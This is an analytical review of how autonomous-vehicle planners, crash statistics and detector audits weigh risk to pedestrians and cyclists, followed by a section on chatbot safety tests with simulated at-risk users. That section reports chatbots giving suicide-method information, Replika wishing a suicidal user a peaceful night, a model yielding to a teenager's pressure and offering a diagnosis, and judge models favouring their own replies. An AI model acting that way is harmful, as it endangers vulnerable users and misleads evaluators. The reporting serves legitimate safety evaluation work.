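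They give J_R the same weight as J_B so that the planner will never increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but the formula in their preprint doesn't quite achieve this. J_B divides by the number of road users, but J_R doesn't. With three road users, a cyclist with a responsibility of 0.5 adds a third of her risk to the cost and subtracts half of it, so putting her in more danger lowers the cost. With ten road users, this happens at any responsibility above 0.1. Dividing J_R by the number of road users would fix it.

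### What 2,000 simulated scenarios found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and handmade traffic scenes. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users.

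The ethical planner's highest risks to other people, especially vulnerable road users, were significantly lower than the selfish planner's, while the risks to the car's occupants were similar. Vulnerable road users still faced higher risks than the occupants because a collision harms them more. Even the selfish planner exposed other people to less risk than the standard planner did, presumably because avoiding a crash usually protects both sides.

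The comparison is good evidence that the planner shifts risk as its designers intended, but weaker evidence that it prevents injuries, because it uses the same risk estimates that the planner minimises. When Geisslinger and colleagues instead added up the harm in simulated accidents, the harm to people outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. They attribute the difference between this result and the comparison of estimated risks to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

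The other vehicles and pedestrians in the test also followed fixed paths whatever the car did, whereas a real driver might brake or a cyclist might swerve when the car pulled out. Because nobody reacted, the team left out the responsibility term. They weighted the remaining principles equally as an example, but proposed no values for the weights or R_max, which they think society should set.

A follow-up, *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023), reports that its method completed more CommonRoad scenarios than the original and caused less total harm. It doesn't settle which weights are right either.

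Kirchmair and Paulo's *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023) is a response to the Munich planner, published in the same journal. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

The worked example supports both complaints. Rawls offered maximin for choices where probabilities are unknown or unreliable, but the planner calculates a probability for every collision and then leaves it out of one term. The principles also conflict over how to pass the cyclist. Weights are meant to settle such conflicts, so conflict alone isn't a good reason to reject a weighted sum. The more serious problem is that nobody has justified the weights, and a small change in them can reverse the decision.

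### Acting on the strongest claim

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) describe the Ethical Valence Theory, which avoids adding up different people's risks. In this theory, every road user has a claim on the car. The claim is stronger the worse the person's injury would be, so it is close to a measure of severity. Each person also has a valence, a rank similar to a priority weight, which reflects how much priority the public thinks such a person should have.

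A "moral profile" combines the two. Under the risk-averse altruist profile, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless the danger to its passenger is severe. Under the threshold egoist profile, it protects the passenger unless the danger to someone with a higher valence is severe. Evans and colleagues define "severe" by a threshold change in speed, typically the one at which the chance of serious injury reaches 10%. The threshold is about 25 km/h for a pedestrian, 28 km/h for a person in a frontal car crash and 20 km/h for a person in a car hit on the driver's side.

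With these thresholds, a small difference in speed can reverse the car's decision. Suppose a car with the altruist profile must either hit a pedestrian, who has the highest valence, or steer into an oncoming car of equal mass. If the two cars are closing at 50 km/h, each one's speed changes by 25 km/h, which is below the threshold, so the car protects the pedestrian. If they are closing at 60 km/h, the change is 30 km/h, which is above the threshold, so the car protects its passenger, even if the pedestrian will almost certainly die and the passenger has only slightly more than a 10% chance of serious injury. A weighted sum would account for the size of both dangers.

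Valences can also be abused. Evans and colleagues consider personal criteria such as age, income and occupation, but acknowledge that ethical rules may allow little more than separating types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians. They also warn against counting age twice, since older people's greater risk of injury already strengthens their claims.

The theory applies only in emergencies, when every available action would endanger the passengers, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. At other times, ordinary software chooses the path for performance and efficiency. The theory therefore does not cover how far to stay from a cyclist on a normal day, the kind of choice that worries Bonnefon and colleagues.

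In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) defends a simpler rule for emergencies. Under this rule, a car should swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path only if it can do so without imposing risks on others. In the example with the pedestrian, the rule would forbid steering into the oncoming car at any speed. It is predictable and doesn't require ranking people, but it would be hard to extend to ordinary driving, because almost any change of position imposes a little risk on somebody.

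### Learning to limit risk

A developer can also train a car to take other people's risk into account instead of having it score a list of paths. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their system, EthicAR, earns rewards for speed, progress and arriving, but must keep a separate measure of ethical risk below a limit. This measure combines the Munich planner's average-risk, equality and worst-harm terms. During training, an adjustable penalty rises when the measure exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. The software also replays dangerous moments more often because they are rare.

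Li and Okhrin trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, and tested it on 75 others. They compared an ethical version with a selfish one, which counted only the danger to its own car. Both had to keep the danger they counted below the same limit.

| Cost limit | Risk to others, ethical | Risk to others, selfish | Risk to own car, ethical | Risk to own car, selfish |
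|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.099 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.157 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.025 |

A simpler agent trained without a risk cost posed a risk of 0.398 to others and 0.082 to itself. In one scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, much as in the worked example. The simpler agent tries to overtake with very little room, while the ethical version of EthicAR stays behind the cyclist.

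Limiting risk at all made a much bigger difference than choosing whose risk to limit. At the strictest limit, the ethical version's advantage over the selfish one was 0.028, which is smaller than the reported spread of each result (about 0.07).

The ethical version was also safer for its own passengers at two of the three limits. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others protects the car too, because each affects the other in traffic. That may be partly true, but a planner that minimised its own risk could not have a higher risk than one with other goals. The selfish version only had to keep its risk under a limit, and was not pushed to reduce it further. The same limit was probably stricter for the ethical version, because its cost function has three terms.

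The ordinary reward also contains harm weights. The car loses 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for running off the road, and 10 for hitting a vehicle. It gains 25 for reaching its destination. Because a crash also forfeits the arrival reward, the total losses for hitting a vulnerable road user and hitting a vehicle are 40 and 35 points, ignoring any delay in earning that reward. The ratio is therefore only 1.14, compared with 1.5 for the collision penalties alone. The ethical cost does not directly change these ratios, since Li and Okhrin chose to treat all road users equally in it. They suggest adding extra weight for vulnerable road users as a simple extension.

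### Weighting road users by category

*Empowering safer socially sensitive autonomous vehicles using human-plausible cognitive encoding* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates the risk involving each road user separately and multiplies it by a "social concern" weight for that person's category. The system then combines the weighted risks into one assessment, an approach inspired by research on how people think, and uses it to choose a manoeuvre. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), where the research team's leader works, a developer could adjust the weights to suit different countries' laws and customs.

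In 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, the system lowered overall risk by 26.3% and risk to vulnerable road users by 22.9%. In accidents, protection improved by 8.3% for the car itself, 17.6% for all road users and 51.7% for vulnerable road users. HKUST says the car also completed its driving tasks 13.9% faster on average, so the lower risk didn't come from driving slowly.

The two figures for vulnerable road users measure different things. HKUST's announcement presents the 51.7% as a cut in potential harm to pedestrians and cyclists, but it measures harm in accidents that occurred. Geisslinger and colleagues saw few accidents in a test of the same size, so this figure may depend on a small number of crashes. The 22.9% reduction in risk is probably more reliable. It is slightly smaller than the reduction for everyone, so vulnerable road users' share of the total risk became about 5% larger than it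 was originally, if overall risk is a simple sum. A developer who measured only that share would wrongly count the result as a failure, even though vulnerable road users were much safer than before.

### Seeing the risk from the other person's position

A driverless car plans its own path, but the driver beside it may be unable to predict that path. Tolksdorf and colleagues describe a driverless car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The manoeuvre may be safe by the car's calculations but alarming, and perhaps dangerous, for the other driver. Their planner therefore estimates each risk twice, first using the car's uncertainty about the other road user and then using that road user's uncertainty about the car.

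They say the Munich planner ignores both this difference and differences in severity. The first criticism is sound, because the planner uses only the car's own predictions, but the second seems unfair, because the Munich harm formula scores each party separately.

Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios with three versions of their planner. The egoistic version minimises the risk from the car's viewpoint, the altruistic version minimises it from the other road users' viewpoints, and the collective version minimises the average of the two, without giving either side priority. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5–8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4–22.3%.

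The altruistic version had the highest total risk. Compared with the collective version, it put the car in much more danger and did not consistently make others much safer. This is a reason to be cautious about setting the passengers' weight to zero.

The collective version barely slowed the car. At the T-junction, which made up 547 of the scenarios, the car travelled about 52 metres on average with either the egoistic or the collective version. Its driving also depended on how well it assumed other drivers could predict its movements. In one merging scene, it took a narrow gap when it assumed they could predict them well, and otherwise slowed down to wait for a larger one. Assuming that others could predict the car's movements could be dangerous if a driver hadn't seen it. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the level of uncertainty by hand because models of what other road users expect are still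 at an early stage.

As in the Munich test, the other traffic didn't react to the car. The example scenes also involved only vehicles. The planner used similar speeds for both viewpoints when it estimated severity, which made the two sides' risks more alike. The results therefore provide little evidence about encounters between a car and a pedestrian, where the difference in severity is greatest and a shift in risk would matter most.

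## How well deployed driving systems protect people outside the car

Companies that run driverless cars rarely publish the weights their software gives to different errors, so outsiders have to look for signs of them in injury records, tests of pedestrian detectors and crash investigations. Injury records count people hurt on real streets, which simulated tests of planners can't do, but it is hard to infer the weights from injury counts.

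### Waymo's injury record

Waymo has published crash data through June 2026, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its injury crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, excluding freeways. The human figure comes from police records, which Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported.

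| Injury crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Everyone else | about 823 | about 159 | 81% | 77–84% |
| Total | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges are 95% intervals that allow for chance in Waymo's own counts but not for errors in the figure for human drivers. The most obvious source of error is the correction for unreported crashes, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Without it, the reduction would still be about 89% for pedestrians and 74% overall. Waymo's cars were also in about 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with an expected 58, but Waymo's summary doesn't split these by type of road user. The company says it hasn't yet driven far enough to compare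 deaths alone.

Waymo doesn't count its own passengers separately either. It counts each crash once, regardless of who or how many people were hurt. Airbag deployments are a rough proxy for harm to passengers. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car were 95% rarer than for human drivers. Crashes that set off airbags only in another vehicle, calculated by subtracting the first group from all airbag crashes, were only about 56% rarer.

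People in other cars therefore seem to gain less than Waymo's passengers, but this is weak evidence that the software gives them a lower weight. When one car rear-ends another, the airbags are more likely to open in the car behind. Front-to-rear crashes make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and a driver behind a Waymo can cause one regardless of what the Waymo does.

### What an overall figure can hide

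Vulnerable road users are involved in only a fifth of the expected injury crashes, so the overall reduction is a poor measure of how well they are protected. If Waymo's cars had injured cyclists 50% more often than human drivers do, in 98 crashes instead of the actual 9, the overall reduction would still have been 73%.

In Waymo's data, the reduction in crashes involving vulnerable road users is at least as large as the reduction in other crashes, so the choice of harm weight hardly matters. The weighted reduction would be 81% if crashes involving vulnerable road users had zero weight and 86% if they counted ten times as much as other crashes. No weight could raise it above 88%.

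*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is less reassuring about cyclists. It counts only the crashes in federal reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers in the same urban areas. Its cars collided with one pedestrian, where human rates would predict about four, and one motorcyclist, where they would predict two or three.

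Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, when human rates would predict about 2.5. Its rate was 19% higher than the human one, but the 95% interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high, so three crashes are too few to show whether cyclists were safer. Operators also have to report very minor contact with cyclists, which could inflate Waymo's count in the IIHS study. Waymo's later figures cover more than five times the distance and make a real increase unlikely, although they count only crashes with injuries. The overall result, a reduction of between 60% and 75%, doesn't show how uncertain the benefit to cyclists was.

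Passenger injuries are harder to compare because many driverless cars are empty when they crash. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless cars from all US operators with human-driven vehicles. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, their figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Empty cars affect the figures for pedestrians and cyclists much less, because a car can injure people outside it whether or not anyone is inside.

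### Do the injury figures reveal a weight?

The 93% reduction doesn't show that Waymo gives pedestrians a high weight. Driverless cars avoid crashes caused by drunk driving, speeding and phone use, so they would probably hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do even if their software gave pedestrians a weight of 1. Injury counts also depend on what other people do. Among the crashes of all driverless-car companies that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting, 20 involved vulnerable road users, and the company's vehicle was the striking vehicle in only 3.

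The figures do help show whether protecting pedestrians endangers people in the cars behind. If Waymo's cars avoided pedestrians by often braking when there was no hazard, other drivers should run into them more often. In the IIHS study, human drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended other cars. With only 13 such crashes, the interval just includes no difference, but there is no sign of an increase. Software with fewer false alarms might do better still, so the result doesn't prove that Waymo has chosen the best balance.

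### Automatic braking in ordinary cars

People outside the car have gained much less from the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. The US research organisation MITRE used data from nine carmakers in *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), and reports that the braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%. The version designed for pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists and wheelchair users, by 9%. Braking for other cars also improved, from a 46% reduction in the oldest models to 52% in the newest.

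Automatic braking halves rear-end crashes but protects pedestrians less well, which a buyer who hears only the rear-end figure might not realize. This gap suggests that pedestrians would benefit from more of the development effort. It doesn't prove that carmakers value pedestrians less, because a person who steps out from between parked cars is harder to detect in time than a car ahead.

Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian braking cut pedestrian crashes by 27%, though according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the effect on dark roads was negligible. A newer IIHS study found that reflective clothing, which helps human drivers see a pedestrian, may hide the wearer from some braking systems. People who had taken care to be visible would then be in more danger, which is awkward for any system that gives less weight to people who have been careless.

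In tests by the motoring association AAA, reported by the AASHTO Journal, cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions in 2025, up from none in 2019. High-visibility clothing again helped some systems but made others fail to detect the pedestrian at all.

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Crash statistics rarely include a pedestrian's skin tone, and there are too few driverless crashes to break down by age, so researchers have tested detectors on labelled street images instead. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), an early audit, found that several models of the time detected darker-skinned pedestrians less well than lighter-skinned ones.

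*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a larger audit of eight detectors on four datasets, found almost no average difference in miss rates by skin tone, but a much larger difference by age. The detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned people and 29.7% of dark-skinned people, and three of them missed light-skinned people significantly more often.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
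|---|---|---|---|
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 1.8 |

Cascade R-CNN was far better than PRNet at detecting both adults and children, but its relative gap between the two groups was much wider, and it missed children five times as often as adults. A developer who chose it for its overall accuracy would be helping children too, but the overall miss rate would barely reflect the gap because adults made up 97% of the labelled people.

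Darkness raised the average miss rate from 19% to 38% for adults and from 41% to 63% for children. Men and women had almost the same miss rate by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

The remedy for these gaps depends on their cause. If detectors miss children because the training data contain few of them, more recordings or a higher training weight should help. If they miss them because children occupy few pixels, the car may need a sharper camera or a lower speed near schools. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to appear small in the images, which makes size a plausible cause. They also removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images, and the gap remained. But they didn't retrain the detectors, so this result doesn't show whether scarce training data cause the gap.

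*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested a detector on 1,000 images for each skin tone because the dataset had few people with darker skin. The detector still found lighter-skinned people somewhat more often, although its confidence in its detections didn't differ significantly by skin tone. Equal test samples make the comparison more reliable but don't change what the detector learned in training. Darkening the images lowered performance for every skin tone.

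More recently, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities (*Beyond Overall Accuracy*, 2025). The detectors did worse on people with their legs together, who are usually standing still, and on people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road. They also did worse when the lower body was hidden, as it can be behind a parked car, than when the head was hidden. In one of the better detectors, a hidden knee raised the miss rate by about 7 percentage points and a hidden eye by about 2.

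Khoshkdahan and colleagues had no labels for age or skin tone, but their method would help explain the gap for children. They repeated their comparisons using only people at least 110 pixels tall, to check whether differences between poses depended on size. Comparing children and adults of equal height in the image would similarly show how much of the age gap is due to size. Retraining with more images of children could then test the effect of scarce data.

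All of these audits tested research models on camera images. They don't measure how often a commercial driverless car misses a child, since the car may also use laser and radar sensors, and its sensors record the same person many times in a few seconds.

### The Uber crash of 2018

Crash investigations can reveal design choices that injury figures don't show. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed account of the software in 2019.

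The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 69 km/h, that was enough time to stop gently. But the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It therefore sometimes treated her as stationary when she was walking into the car's lane.

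The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in such emergencies, because false alarms had raised concerns about needless violent manoeuvres. If the hazard was still there after the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

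Under the rule, hitting someone more slowly counted as no improvement. The car was travelling at 69 km/h and was about 23 metres from the pedestrian when it detected the danger. Braking at once at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. In the Saadé model, that lowers a 49-year-old's risk of death from 32% to under 1%. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 16 km/h before impact in the other 3.

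Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. With an alert driver, a needless emergency stop might well be more dangerous than a short delay in braking. Uber in effect weighted missed hazards on the assumption that the driver would catch them, but it didn't make sure that she would. She was watching a video on her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

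A higher weight for pedestrians would not have fixed Uber's software by itself, because the weight applies only if the software includes "pedestrian" among the possible labels for an object. The software would also have had to allow for people crossing anywhere, keep track of their movements when it changed their label, and brake even when it was too late to stop.

### A child hit at low speed

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. Teoh and colleagues note that the child had minor injuries and that the NTSB opened an investigation. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall vehicle, and the car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before impact. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h.

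If that is right, braking spared the child a worse injury even though it couldn't prevent the collision, a benefit that Uber's rule left out. A count of injury crashes also leaves it out, because the count would include one pedestrian crash at either speed. The comparison covers only what happened after the child appeared. A planner that gave enough weight to children it couldn't yet detect might have approached the parked vehicles more slowly, delaying its passengers by a few seconds.

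### What official tests reward

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, publishes its weights. From 2023 to 2025 it scored cars separately for adult passengers, child passengers, vulnerable road users and driver-assistance features. A car needed a minimum score in each area to earn five stars, so excellent protection for passengers couldn't make up for a poor result for pedestrians.

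Of the 63 points Euro NCAP offered for protecting vulnerable road users, 36 depended on how badly the front of the car would injure someone it hit. Avoiding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists earned up to 9 points for each group. The scoring rewarded softer bonnets as well as better detection, which is sensible because some collisions are unavoidable. In 2026 Euro NCAP reorganised its ratings into safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety, so vulnerable road users no longer have their own headline score.

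The US government's rule on automatic emergency braking, issued in April 2024, sets a pass mark instead of awarding points. Cars must brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 145 km/h, but only up to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The rule also limits false alarms, for example by testing whether a car brakes for a steel plate in the road. As issued, it gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The main carmakers' association sued in January 2025 to overturn it.

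The US tests use an adult dummy in daylight and darkness, but a child dummy, which runs out from behind parked cars, only in daylight. They don't include cyclists, wheelchair users or anyone pushing a bicycle. A car could therefore pass every test and still fail at night to brake for children, the group that detectors missed most often in the audit by Li and colleagues.

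## Testing chatbots on at-risk users

Researchers can't endanger at-risk people to test a chatbot, so they have a language model play someone in crisis. Another model then grades the chatbot's replies, using criteria that clinicians wrote or reviewed. These tests have found large differences between chatbots, but the rankings can depend on how researchers combine the grades. The main studies from 2026 also don't compare their scores with harm to real people.

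### Too few crises in ordinary traffic

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random test set of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message. If the chatbot answered every such message badly, its overall score would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. Measuring its failure rate on these messages to within five percentage points would take about 400 of them, which would require sampling about 4 million messages at random.

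In the harder self-harm tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), typically no single message shows what the user intends, though the whole conversation can make it clear. With simulated users, researchers can create as many crises as they need, let each one develop over 10 or 20 exchanges, and repeat it with one detail changed.

### Vulnerable users and healthy controls

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities with six intents. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment. The intents included seeking approval for a risky action and relying on the chatbot for closeness. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up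 to ten exchanges. A judge model scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

The chatbots' behaviour was most concerning towards users with psychosis or mania, and least concerning towards users with OCD. The team also simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six intents, and the chatbots' behaviour towards them was significantly less concerning. This supports weighting errors by who receives them. Praising someone's energy and big plans may be harmless for a healthy person but dangerous for someone in a manic episode. The comparison doesn't show whether the chatbots gave vulnerable users worse replies or similar replies that were riskier for them, but a harm-weighted test should count both.

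Behaviour also tended to become more concerning as conversations went on. When the team replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average. That is a small change on a ten-point scale, so one good reply seems unlikely to make the rest of such a conversation safe.

### From suicidal thoughts to a plan

The audit accessed chatbots through developer interfaces. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public products instead. Its test, MIRROR-Eval, simulates six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, at two stages of a suicidal crisis, first with suicidal thoughts but no plan, and later with a plan. The team ran 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each. A judge model checked them for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, or "red flags",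 such as shaming the user, taking the place of professional care or giving information about methods.

Companion apps, which offer users a character to befriend, averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. The table breaks these averages down by product and stage, adding up the published counts for the nine behaviours. (A few of the sums differ slightly from the paper's own totals.)

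| Red flags per conversation | Suicidal thoughts | Suicidal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 14.8 | 19.7 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 10.6 | 21.1 |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12.2 | 17.8 |
| Replika | 6.1 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The average for general-purpose chatbots is misleading because Grok accounts for more than half of it. Without Grok, it would be about 2.9. Gemini and GPT-5.5 did better once the user had a plan, perhaps because the danger was more explicit, while Grok and every companion app did much worse. In one conversation, Replika wished the simulated widow a peaceful night after she said she was about to act on her plan.

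Recognising a crisis didn't guarantee a safe response. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations had at least five red flags.

### When a teenager pushes back

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how a teenager's behaviour affects a chatbot's safety. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, and the team expanded them into 983 versions. When a chatbot set a limit, for example by declining to make a diagnosis, the team copied the conversation and varied what the simulated teenager did next. In one copy the teenager accepted the limit, and in another the teenager used emotional pressure to keep asking. The copies were identical up to that point, so any difference between them comes from the teenager's response, apart from random variation in the models.

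The team ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots and graded them on 22 criteria. When users pushed back, the failure rate rose by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental-health diagnosis and 9.7 for medication advice. In one example, a 16-year-old with nightmares asked repeatedly whether they had post-traumatic stress disorder. Claude Sonnet 5.5 first said it couldn't diagnose anyone, but several messages later it said the disorder was likely.

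These comparisons cover only conversations in which the chatbot set a limit. A chatbot that gives a diagnosis at the first request can't get worse under pressure, so a small increase doesn't necessarily mean a chatbot is firm.

In half of the conversations, an added instruction told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and asked it to put safety first. The overall failure rate was 24.9% with this instruction and 43.3% without it. The instruction helped most with emotional dependence on the chatbot, where failures fell from 54% to 15%. But many of those failures became partial passes, and the share of full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%. Chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where those signs arose.

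For nine of the chatbots, the team could also read the model's saved reasoning. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning didn't identify the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the criterion required, and 14% when it identified the risk and planned every required step. The last group may include easier cases, but the figures are consistent with MIRROR-Eval's finding that recognizing a crisis isn't enough to handle it well.

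### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 conversations in the same proportions as ordinary traffic. The numbers below are invented.

| Conversations with a bad reply | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users (9,900) | 2% | 3% |
| Distressed users (90) | 10% | 20% |
| Suicidal users (10) | 40% | 10% |
| **Score (lower is better)** | | |
| Total bad conversations | 211 | 316 |
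| Average of the three rates | 17% | 11% |
| Worst group's rate | 40% | 20% |
| Severity-weighted total (weights 1, 10 and 100) | 688 | 577 |

Chatbot A has fewer bad conversations, but B does better on the other three scores. Averaging the three rates gives each suicidal user 990 times the weight of an ordinary user, because there are 990 times as many ordinary users. This weight depends on how common each group is, and the 2026 audit and MIRROR-Eval apply something similar when they give every simulated profile the same number of conversations.

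B has the better severity-weighted total only if a bad reply to a suicidal user counts more than 63 times as much as one to an ordinary user (with the weight for distressed users held at 10). The worst-group score can be calculated without choosing that number but, like maximin, it leaves out everyone outside the worst group.

Weighting can change the ranking of models in published results in the same way. In MIRROR-Eval, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.7 red flags per conversation across both stages and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.4. Most of GPT-5.5's flags were for displacing human connection. Claude had more flags for moving the user towards harmful action or giving information about methods, with 0.31 per conversation compared with 0.01 for GPT-5.5. If those two behaviours count four times as much as the others, Claude's score rises to 2.6 and GPT-5.5's stays at 2.4. A factor of four seems modest for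 behaviour that could help someone carry out a suicide.

Mock and colleagues' results with the added instruction show a similar reversal. Across all criteria, Grok 4.5 failed less often than MiMo v2.6 Pro (21.8% versus 25.8%), but it failed more often on acute dangers such as suicide, abuse and eating disorders (35.7% versus 22.1%). Grok's overall score is better mainly because it gave fewer diagnoses and other inappropriate medical responses.

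Their headline figures also use a worst-case rule. A chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario, so 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. With about nine versions per scenario, a chatbot with an independent 10% chance of failing each conversation would fail at least one version 61% of the time. When the team separately scored the cases where the teenager accepted help and those where the teenager declined it, the failure rates were 19.9% and 23.7%. The worst-case rule is reasonable for checking whether a protection holds however a teenager behaves, but the result depends on how many versions the researchers try.

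### Are the simulated users realistic?

Clinicians generally found the simulated messages believable. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 doctors rated 80% of them as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial. Four clinicians reviewed the simulated teenager chosen by Mock and colleagues, rating it very realistic in 7 of 12 assessments and mostly realistic in the other 5. No actual teenagers checked its messages.

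The audit's simulated users could write believable messages and still be unusual, because they were told to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, and a conversation could end as soon as they succeeded. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", because 30 profiles can't cover the variety of real patients. But the adversarial instructions could inflate the estimate, so the results are neither a lower nor an upper limit on the risk to real users. They are more useful for comparing chatbots that faced the same pressure.

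A different limit of MIRROR-Eval is that its simulated people live in Singapore and some use Singlish, a local form of English that chatbots trained mainly on American or European text may handle differently. Liao and colleagues suggest adding real transcripts from crisis services. Comparing these with the simulated conversations would show, for example, whether real callers reveal a plan as readily as simulated ones.

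### Do model judges agree with clinicians?

The judge's ratings in the audit had a correlation of 0.49 with individual doctors' ratings, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. The judge did about as well as another doctor, but that is a low standard when the doctors disagreed so much. Only ten doctors stated a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. The judge agreed more closely with a psychiatrist who rated whole conversations, but he had led the study and helped design the profiles.

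Model judges may also share mistakes. The ratings of two judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.91, far higher than either figure for doctors, though the judges rated whole conversations and the doctors rated single exchanges. In a separate check, models rated their own replies 0.9 points less concerning than other models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the safest average score in the audit, 1.02, but it also played the simulated users. When OpenAI's GPT-5 served as both user and judge instead, Claude's score rose to 1.9. That is still below the next-best score of 3.02, but that score comes from the original audit, not a rerun with GPT-5.

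Mock and colleagues found that their judge matched the majority of clinicians 91% of the time. In most of those matches, both agreed that a criterion didn't apply to the conversation. When both rated a reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, based on only 58 ratings.

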